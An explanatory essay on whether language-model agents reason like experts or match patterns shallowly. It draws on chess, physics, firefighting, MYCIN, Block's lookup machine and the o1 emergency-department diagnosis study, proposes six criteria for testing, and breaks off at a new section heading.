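# Do language-model agents reason like experts? Expert workflows, pattern matching and the evidence that can tell them apart

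## How experts reason, and what a language-model agent is

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can use tools, see the results and decide what to do next. These agents now match or beat professionals on many expert tasks. It is harder to tell whether they also work the way professionals do, because an answer alone shows little about the reasoning that produced it.

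Whether an agent reasons like an expert affects how far people can trust it on new cases. People trust a physician beyond the cases she has already treated because they know roughly how physicians train and work, and where they tend to go wrong. An agent with the same record of correct answers may use a method that works just as well on the next unusual patient, or one that fails. Psychologists have studied expert thinking since the 1940s, and their findings challenge the usual framing, in which a system either "really reasons" or "merely matches patterns".

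### One patient, two workups

Medicine has long had a format for showing how a physician reasons. In the early 1900s, Richard Cabot of Massachusetts General Hospital began holding seminars in which an expert received a former patient's file, asked for more detail and worked towards a diagnosis, which the audience could then compare with the pathologists' conclusion. The New England Journal of Medicine has printed transcripts for more than a century, according to an article on Harvard Medical School's website. In one recent case, the physician Gurpreet Dhaliwal and an AI system named Dr. CaBot both discussed a 36-year-old man with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each received the same presentation and first images, and neither had access to the other's reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. Catherine Caruso reported for Harvard Medical School that the journal had never before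 published an AI-generated diagnosis beside a clinician's in this series.

Suppose that a physician and an agent in this position name the same disease. The physician may have started from one odd finding, formed a suspicion, looked for a result that would rule it out and found none. The agent may have done the same. Or the file may simply have resembled a published case that had this disease as its answer, which is no idle worry with a system like Dr. CaBot, whose training covered all the hospital's published case records. (A well-read physician has seen a good many of them too.)

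A cognitive workflow is the sequence of judgements and actions a person takes to get from a problem to a conclusion, including checks and changes of plan. Two workflows can reach the same answer but differ in what prompted the first hypothesis, which facts influenced the conclusion and what would have overturned it. Two good physicians may ask their questions in different orders, so a fair comparison must allow for harmless differences and focus on those that would lead to different answers on another patient.

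### The loop inside an agent

The base model is the trained language model inside the agent. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To open a patient's file or run a literature search, it needs a scaffold, the software that prompts it, passes on its tool calls and keeps its history. A tool call is a short piece of text, in an agreed format, that requests an action, such as a search for papers on fever with an enlarged spleen. The scaffold picks out the request, runs the search, adds the results to the history and returns the history to the base model, which writes the next step. The cycle repeats until the base model writes a final answer or the scaffold stops it at a set limit.

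This division of labour makes it hard to say whose workflow one is looking at. If the scaffold's instructions tell the base model to list three alternative diagnoses before it answers, the list mostly shows how the scaffold's designers think a diagnosis should go. The same base model in a barer scaffold might never look for an alternative. (The vocabulary is unsettled too: many practitioners say "harness" where others say "scaffold", a confusion that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) sets out to clear up.)

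The base model also writes a reasoning trace before and between its actions, which includes what the findings suggest, what to try next, and sometimes second thoughts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "trace" more broadly in its guidance on testing agents, to mean the complete record of a run, including all tool calls and results. It distinguishes that record from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Comparing an agent with an expert requires both the record and the outcome, as well as some reason to believe that the reasoning trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

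### What a chess master sees

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think and found surprisingly few differences. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and searched no deeper, but the moves they considered were better. De Groot also noticed that a master who had seen a position for five seconds could rebuild it almost perfectly.

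In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. On random arrangements of the pieces, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

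Chase and Simon proposed that the master has an ordinary short-term memory, with room for perhaps five items, but fills it with chunks, which are groups of four or five related pieces made familiar by years of play. In a follow-up with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master recognised four of the games, yet he recalled those positions hardly better than the rest, with 83 per cent of the pieces correct against 79. He was therefore recognising groups of pieces that recur across thousands of games rather than looking up a stored game.

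In later experiments, chess players recalled positions less well when the board was shown in mirror image, even though mirroring preserves every attack and defence. This suggests that a chunk is a concrete pattern on particular squares. Later work also qualified the result for random boards by showing that strong players keep a small advantage there. The original study had only one player at each level, but its broad finding has held up well.

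Search still matters. In the theory of chess skill that grew out of this work, a familiar pattern suggests a move, the master imagines playing it, and the imagined position brings more patterns to mind, which suggest further moves.

### Sorting physics problems

Physicists' patterns lie much further from the surface of a problem than chess players' chunks do from the board. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The students sorted the problems by how they would solve them, and did so without pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating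 disks, and seven paired two problems with blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike because both can be solved using conservation of energy.

A second study used 20 new problems that varied surface features and underlying principles independently. Two of the problems had identical wording up to the final question but required different laws. A novice sorted the problems entirely by surface features, and put two momentum problems under energy because their text mentioned energy. A professor's sorting matched the researchers' classification by principle on all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student was in between, grouping problems by principle but then subdividing the groups by whether a problem involved a spring.

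The experts were also matching patterns, but they had to derive the features they matched. Two physicists who explained their choices cited features such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces, which the problem texts do not state. Deriving these features takes time, which may be why the experts needed 18 minutes for the first sort and the novices 12. One expert usually had a candidate principle in mind after reading a fifth of a problem, and used the rest of the text to confirm or reject it. Experts also knew when their principles apply. When the topic was inclined planes, one expert started with Newton's laws and the conservation of energy, and gave the conditions for using each. An undergraduate talked about angles, masses and friction, and mentioned energy only at the end.

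The study is less secure than its fame suggests. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, report that attempts to replicate it frequently fail because the results depend heavily on which problems people sort. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, got contrasting results from ordinary classes. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on deep structure when they judged whether two problems had similar solutions, but that surface resemblance clearly hurt their performance. A test that fails any machine affected by wording would therefore fail physicists too.

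### Decisions at a fire

To learn how people decide when they have only seconds, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years of experience, about incidents that had tested them. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they identified 156 points at which the officer in command could have done something else. At 127 of these, he had recognised the situation as typical of its kind and done what such situations call for. There was any sign that he had compared options in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. Commanders mostly did not feel that they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. Commanders hardly ever matched the scene to one particular past fire; hundreds of house fires had merged in memory into a prototype.

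The prototype's usefulness is clearest in a case where it did not fit. An officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at the apparent seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

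When an oil pumping station burned for almost a week, the local crews had few prototypes to draw on because they had never dealt with anything like it. The commanders there did weigh options, nearly always in groups, and eventually brought in consultants.

All this relies on memory, in some cases of fires more than five years earlier. The researchers inferred many of the classifications and did not formally measure whether two coders would agree. They set out to describe how commanders decide and did not assess how often the decisions were right.

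### When intuition deserves trust

That last question brought Klein together with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). Both accept the definition given by Simon, who worked on the chess experiments, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

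Expert intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition. Share prices and long-range political forecasts do not, however experienced the forecaster. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

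In the fireground model, Kahneman and Klein also describe how the commander tests a plan that comes to mind through recognition. This step is slower and deliberate. The commander imagines carrying out the plan, fixes any problems, and moves to the next most plausible plan if the problems can't be fixed.

Experts' own reports are a limited guide to how they reason. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell which infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first they could not describe how. Interviewers had to go through specific incidents with them to identify the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Experts' confidence is also a poor guide to whether their judgments are right, since it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Experts may also be skilled at only some of the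 tasks in their field. An auditor, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. Success on one medical task is therefore weak evidence that a physician or an agent will succeed at another.

### Routine and adaptive experts

Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, distinguish routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast, accurate and automatic as long as their materials and circumstances stay the same, but their skill can fail when conditions change. Adaptive experts can respond to such changes by modifying a known procedure or inventing a new one. Hatano and Inagaki imagine an amateur gardener who has followed instructions to raise the same flowers many times in a greenhouse with automatic heat and humidity, without knowing what the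 plants need. A farmer who has grown rice through good and bad years has had to learn what the crop needs, and can cope with strange weather or a new disease.

Routine expertise can look impressive even when it is narrow. Abacus masters learn to calculate on an imagined abacus. The best could quickly repeat a series of 15 digits, forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was no better than other people's.

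On this account, the adaptive expert also knows why the procedure works. Hatano and Inagaki suggest that an observer can recognize this knowledge when the person can explain why the skill works, or at least can tell good variations of it from bad ones or modify it when the constraints change. They suggest that varied tasks encourage this knowledge and that rewards for correct results discourage it, because people who work for a reward stick to the safe version of the procedure. They acknowledge that there was little evidence when they wrote, and the gardener and the farmer are illustrations rather than data.

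### Why "reasoning or pattern matching" is too coarse

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi draws a familiar contrast in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026): "Where a human judges, a model correlates." He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but he found that the models' justifications followed patterns of wording, while people appealed to facts and past events.

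This description of human judgement is hard to reconcile with the firefighters. A commander who reads heat, noise and steam and immediately knows what to do is making good use of correlations he learned from earlier fires. Justifications are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the nurses explained their own correct judgements so poorly. Quattrociocchi has a stronger point about where the patterns come from, because a language model learns largely from what people have written, whereas the commander learned from fires. He also holds that a model cannot check its output against the world. That is no longer true of the set-up, at least, because an agent that runs a program and gets back an error message has received information from outside its training text. Experiments are needed to find out whether it then uses that information well.

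Researchers who draw on cognitive science tend to count pattern recognition as part of reasoning. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) list 28 elements of reasoning, including pattern recognition, abstraction, verification and backtracking. Yet they write that evaluation is impossible without criteria that separate reasoning from pattern matching. These statements are consistent only if "pattern matching" in the second means matching on shallow features without catching the errors. Whether a system does this depends on which patterns it uses and what it does with them, which can be tested.

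The agent with the septic patient could have reached its diagnosis by matching a pattern as concrete as a phrase from a published case, or as abstract as an infection that keeps reseeding the blood from a hidden source. Rewording the patient's file would disrupt a match to the phrase but should largely preserve a match to the abstract pattern, allowing for some sensitivity to surface features, which physicists also show. It also matters what the agent does after the diagnosis first appears in its reasoning trace. It might spend the remaining steps collecting support, whereas the physicist who reads on to see whether her principle fits and the commander who imagines his plan being carried out are making checks that can show they are wrong.

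A result may also not fit the hypothesis, such as a scan that shows no source of infection when the diagnosis requires one. The officer in the burning house had no better theory, but he treated the mismatch as information and acted on it. An agent might drop its hypothesis, order another test, or explain the scan away and carry on. Agents that responded in these three ways would get the same score on patients whose results all fit.

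## Following a procedure and understanding why it works

Researchers have to infer a language-model agent's method from what it does. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, is a useful comparison because its method is known. Researchers at Stanford University built it to advise physicians on infections and wrote its medical knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. One rule covered patients with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, when the evidence of the organism was only circumstantial. If such a patient was taking corticosteroids, the rule gave some weight to E. coli (0.4 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) and less to two other bacteria. To find the cause of an infection, the program tried every rule with a conclusion about the cause and asked the physician for the facts required to apply those rules.

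### MYCIN against the Stanford faculty

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules picked the patients. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

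The raters found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent and the student got 30 per cent. MYCIN never missed a treatable organism. Neither did the patients' own physicians, but they often gave several broad-spectrum drugs at once to be safe.

Ten cases is a small sample, the raters disagreed considerably, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. The result still supports the claim that the program was about as good as the specialists on this task. Yu and colleagues listed other useful abilities, including justifying its recommendations when a physician asked. William Clancey, one of the co-authors, was finding that this ability was very limited.

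### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. Clancey knew what every word in it meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled asking himself how MYCIN could be said to reason if it did not understand the rule.

Physicians avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it binds in growing bone and discolours the permanent teeth, and people do not want blackened teeth. Clancey (1982) set out this chain of causes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. MYCIN's rule included only the child's age and the ban on the drug, without the steps that connect them.

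For most patients, the missing links make no difference. They matter when a child has a potentially fatal infection and tetracycline is the drug that would stop it. A physician who knows that the drug harms children's teeth can weigh that harm against the child's life and prescribe it. As Clancey puts it, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." MYCIN's developers could have added an exception for this case, but only if they had foreseen it, and the exception would also have lacked the reasons behind it.

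Clancey's other example is an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area, so a rule that looks for travel to the valley would count against the right diagnosis. A physician who knows how the disease reaches people can see that these patients caught it without traveling there. Clancey bases both examples on how MYCIN was built and does not report running the program on such patients.

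He discovered the gap while building GUIDON, a tutoring program meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. If a physician asked MYCIN why it was asking whether a patient's defences against infection were weakened, it displayed the rule that used the answer. If the physician asked why again, it displayed the rule that depended on that one. It could not explain why any of these rules was true. The order of its questions often had no medical reason either, since it tried competing rules in numerical order. Its knowledge base did not even state that E. coli is a bacterium.

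Unlike MYCIN, a language model is trained on text that includes pharmacology textbooks, so it can probably recite the whole causal chain from growing bone to stained teeth. It is still unclear whether that chain affects what the model prescribes.

### A machine that only looks things up

Careful choice of patients would have exposed MYCIN's limits. The philosopher Ned Block argued that in principle a machine could have no understanding and yet pass every such test. His target was a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. (Current language models pass this test, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).)

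In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who list every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block holds that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

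Block also describes a chess player named Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he can play chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, but he does not require that process to resemble a human one. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent because they thought by quite different means. His argument rules out certain processes, such as lookup, and leaves the rest open, so an agent could reason well about a patient without reasoning as a physician does.

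An obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block himself calculated its size. He took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, guessed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a much shorter exchange, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words.

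Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition. It is much less worrying as a hypothesis about a real system. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. A system that keeps answering correctly beyond the limits of any table it could hold must be working the answers out somehow. These limits are hard to find for language models, which have learned from so much text that researchers often cannot tell which problems are new to them. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because nobody had written down the solutions. Stored answers therefore cannot easily explain the AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics that Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) discusses, although a system might still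 reach them by matching at a more abstract level, for example by recognising which known technique suits a problem.

Block's paper briefly raises a more realistic worry. He suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small store of conversations with a bag of tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. It picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them, and it was convincing enough that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. A large store of partly memorized cases and some good shortcuts could likewise be enough to answer many of the questions on a medical examination.

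*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes that Block needed to look inside his machine. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that evidence from inside language models, which they sort into a grasp of concepts, of facts and of principles, makes it increasingly hard to treat a model as an approximation of Block's table. They also report that models store some training passages word for word. The same model can therefore look up one answer and work out another, so it is useful to ask which it is doing on the task at hand.

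### What a person who understands can do

MYCIN lacked what is usually called understanding why, which philosophers distinguish from knowing facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot, but seems to understand very little.

The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats understanding as a set of abilities, which makes it easier to test. Suppose p is true because of q. A person who understands why p can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude p when told q, and give q as the explanation when told p. She can also do both for a similar pair, p′ and q′.

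A physician should not give tetracycline to a particular six-year-old because it would permanently discolour her teeth. A student can memorise both the recommendation and the reason. The same reason applies to a pregnant woman of 30, although she is far above the age limit. Her own teeth finished forming long ago, but those of the fetus have not. A physician who understood the child's case can work this out. MYCIN also checked for pregnancy, but only because its developers had provided for it separately.

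Some philosophers object that anyone who knows a correct explanation must already have these abilities. Even if they are right, a tester would still have to use neighbouring cases, because a memorised explanation sounds the same as an understood one on the original case.

### Experts who cannot justify their rules

Hills's list includes explaining in one's own words, which many experts would struggle to do. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Other answers came so slowly and tentatively that the physicians were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A good rule can even come with a false justification. Medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. The sign is still useful, although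 biologists have discredited the explanation.

If MYCIN fails because it lacks justifications, these physicians seem to fail for the same reason. Clancey answers that experts leave out the intermediate steps because those steps hardly change from one patient to the next. A student who derived every diagnosis from first principles would be slow. Physicians reason about causes when something is odd. If Streptococcus viridans, which normally lives in the mouth, turns up in a patient's heart, they ask how it got there and whether the patient has had dental work recently. They also reason about causes after settling on a diagnosis, to check that everything fits.

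An expert and a rule-follower may therefore do the same thing with an ordinary patient and differ only with an unusual one. But Clancey grants that the causal models behind experts' rules may be incomplete, or that the experts may never have learned them. For those rules, the physicians may have had no more causal knowledge to fall back on than MYCIN did.

Clancey later became more sceptical about justifications as well. In 1982 he treated them as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but by 1993 he saw them as rationales that people construct and revise as circumstances change, and thought any number could be given for or against a rule. He also wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find new patients for whom it failed and to explain why.

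### Learning from a horse

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, would like AI researchers to work more in that spirit. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists cannot rely on their subjects to explain themselves and have learned to distrust their own tendency to read human thoughts into familiar behaviour.

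Her central example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He answered correctly even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. He had learned to use tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. As long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, a horse that could add would have tapped the same number of times as one that could read faces.

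Such disputes can take years. In 2007, a group reported that babies preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce, babies preferred the puppet from whichever scene included it. The first group's lead author replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell does not take a side on what babies know, but she values the habit of trying to disprove hypotheses, including her own, and finds it rare in AI.

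The rival explanations are different for language models. A model may have met the test questions in training. It may piece an answer together from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, or exploit an accidental clue in the way the test was written. Examiners can mostly ignore these possibilities with people, who can memorise far less text. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) oppose treating models' scores on human tests as evidence of human-like traits, and call for tests designed for AI.

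Mitchell's six principles include designing control experiments for alternative strategies, varying the test items, and being curious about the mechanism behind a score. She complains that most published evaluations report only accuracy on one benchmark. She says they omit whether the model gives the same answer twice, whether small changes make it fail, and whether the score measures the ability it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported her view that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

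The same caution should apply to failures, which are as easy to misread as successes if a model really is an unfamiliar kind of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who treat thinking as all or nothing and conclude that models cannot think at all because they fail at one type of task that people can do.

### Six criteria

Based on these arguments, the table lists six things to look for. In it, "expert reasoning" means reaching a conclusion from the features that matter, knowing when the method applies, and running checks that could overturn the result. "Shallow matching" means reusing the answer from similar-looking cases without such checks.

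| Criterion | Expert reasoning predicts | Shallow matching predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to altered cases | The answer survives new wording and changes when a relevant fact changes | The answer shifts with the wording, or stays the same when a relevant fact changes |
| Knowing when a rule fails | The usual procedure gives way when its reason no longer holds or something outweighs it | The usual procedure applies wherever the case looks usual |
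| Revising beliefs on contrary evidence | A strong contrary result weakens or removes the hypothesis | The first answer survives, and the contrary result drops out or gets explained away |
| Consistency between stating and using a rule | The stated rule predicts the answers to new cases | A correct statement goes with answers that break it |
| Calibrated confidence | Confidence matches accuracy and falls when a case is strange | Confidence follows how familiar the case looks |
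| An internal mechanism that fits | Changing the internal state for a relevant feature changes the answer accordingly | The states that drive the answer track surface cues |

A transfer test needs to change only the wording in some cases and a relevant fact in others. Rewording a six-year-old's notes should not change the advice on tetracycline, but changing her age to 26 should remove the objection to the drug. A system that always gave the same advice would pass a test that changed only the wording. It is fair to judge systems against experts' performance on the same altered cases, because wording affects experts too, as Hardiman and colleagues found with physicists.

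Testers can check whether a system knows when a rule fails by giving it the case of the child with the lethal infection. They also need a case where the rule should hold, in which a child has a mild infection and several other drugs are available. Otherwise, a system that breaks rules too readily would pass the test.

Tests of belief revision need a similar control. A reliable scan that shows no source of infection should lower the agent's confidence in its diagnosis. But if one doubtful lab result conflicts with ten solid findings, a good physician repeats the test and keeps the diagnosis for now. An agent that gives up its hypothesis whenever anything contradicts it, or whenever a user objects, is not weighing evidence.

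Consistency between stating and using a rule matters more for language models than it did for MYCIN, because models are trained on so many explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models write and what they do as agents. A tester can ask a model for a rule and then give it cases that the rule decides. Mitchell's group asks models for both the answer to a visual puzzle and the rule behind it, since a correct answer can come from a rule that the puzzle's author never intended. Stating a rule correctly and then breaking it without a reason is much more suspicious than using a rule without being able to state it. The nurses who recognised infections before they could say how were experts, and they were using rules they could not state.

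Calibrated confidence means that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. This criterion is weaker than the others because experts are often badly calibrated, and a shallow pattern matcher could learn from experience how often its matches succeed and so be well calibrated on familiar cases. A drop in confidence when familiar-looking cases start to go wrong is a more telling sign.

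Only the mechanism criterion directly addresses Block's argument. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify a network's internal computations, then intervene on them to see whether the output changes as expected. A mechanism can meet the criterion without resembling anything in a human brain, by Block's reasoning about the Martians. In the tetracycline case, the model would meet it if it represented both the harm to the child's teeth and the danger of the infection, and if altering either representation changed its prescription in the right direction.

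### How much a result should count

A result is informative to the extent that one hypothesis makes it more likely than the other does. The likelihood ratio expresses this for a piece of evidence E:

likelihood ratio = P(E given expert reasoning) / P(E given shallow matching)

P stands for probability. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

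Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system that reasons like an expert would pass a certain medical examination with probability 0.9, and a shallow matcher would pass with probability 0.8 because the questions resemble thousands of published ones. A pass is then 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, times as likely for the expert reasoner, so someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of expert reasoning at about 53 per cent. An altered-problem test changes a problem's surface or its conditions and checks whether the answers change as they should. Suppose an expert reasoner would pass this test with probability 0.8 and a shallow matcher with probability 0.2. A pass is then 4 times as likely for the expert reasoner, and moves even odds to 80 per cent. Passing the altered-problem test is stronger evidence of expert reasoning, although an expert reasoner is less likely to pass it than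 the examination.

Failing the altered-problem test is also evidence. With the same invented numbers, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, which lowers the probability that the agent reasons like an expert from 50 to 20 per cent. This is well short of proof, because expert reasoners sometimes fail too.

MYCIN lacked the causal knowledge behind its rules, yet it got the highest rating in a blinded comparison with specialists. The lower number in the fraction, the chance of a high score without understanding, therefore can't be very small for that kind of test. It can also change over time. If the altered problems appear online and a later model trains on them, a shallow matcher's chance of passing might rise from 0.2 to 0.7, and the ratio for a pass would fall from 4 to about 1.1.

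Testers also cannot build a strong case by repeating a weak test. Ten passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would give a combined ratio of about 2.6 if they were independent. But whatever lets a shallow pattern matcher pass one test probably helps it pass the others. Different kinds of evidence add more, such as a pass on altered problems together with a hypothesis dropped at the right moment. Both should come from the same sort of task, because an agent, like a person, may be expert at some tasks in a field and not at others.

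## Comparing an agent's results with those of professionals

Most studies that compare AI systems with professionals use the design of the MYCIN evaluation, in which both do the same task, blinded graders mark the answers, and the professionals' scores serve as a baseline. If the tasks differed, one side might have had easier cases. Graders who knew that a machine had written an answer might mark it more harshly or more kindly. Without a baseline, a score of 66 per cent could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the cases were.

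### Second opinions in an emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, applied this design to real patients. They copied staff notes from the records of 79 randomly selected patients admitted from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The notes came from three moments: triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; the emergency physician's examination; and admission to a ward or intensive care. For each moment, two experienced physicians and OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, listed up to five possible diagnoses. The model received text and returned a list, so it was working as a base model, not an agent.

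Two other physicians had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish the correct diagnosis. They then scored the lists, and a list passed if it contained that diagnosis or something very close. To hide who had written what, the researchers cut every answer down to a list of diseases and spelled out the abbreviations. When asked to guess whether a person or a machine had written a list, both graders answered "can't tell" more than 80 per cent of the time.

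| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The journal Science published the study in spring 2026, with 76 patients and very similar results. At triage, o1 was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). (Some news reports name the model as o1-preview, which the researchers used in their other experiments. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, correctly names o1.)

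In the 79-patient version, o1's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and three at admission. The two physicians differed from each other by six patients at admission, so a different pair could have changed the result. Both specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and worked from notes without seeing the patients.

The notes matter more for the question of expert reasoning because, from the second stage on, they included the treating physician's account of the decisions made so far. Other people had chosen what to ask, what to examine and which tests to run, and o1 read the results. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he considers the models very good at combining information that a physician has already gathered and selected,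 but not at the rest of diagnosis, such as examining the patient, phoning other people and searching the record. He still thinks the study established that the models' diagnostic scores don't come only from tidy textbook cases.

The same researchers ran five other experiments with o1-preview. The results were mixed, although the preprint reports "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview scored 86 per cent, while physicians using the usual reference works scored 34. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97 per cent and the physicians 74, a difference just short of statistical significance. It did not list significantly more of the dangerous diseases that a physician must not miss. In estimating how likely a disease was before and after a test, it did about as well as GPT-4, a much older model.

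In one of these experiments, graders scored written reasoning on a ten-point scale that medical educators use. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, and experienced physicians on 28 of 80. The scale measures how well a note documents the reasoning behind a diagnosis, so the scores are not direct evidence of how the model or the physicians reasoned. A fluent writer has an advantage whatever process produced the diagnosis, and busy physicians write short notes.

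### Letting the system choose its own tests

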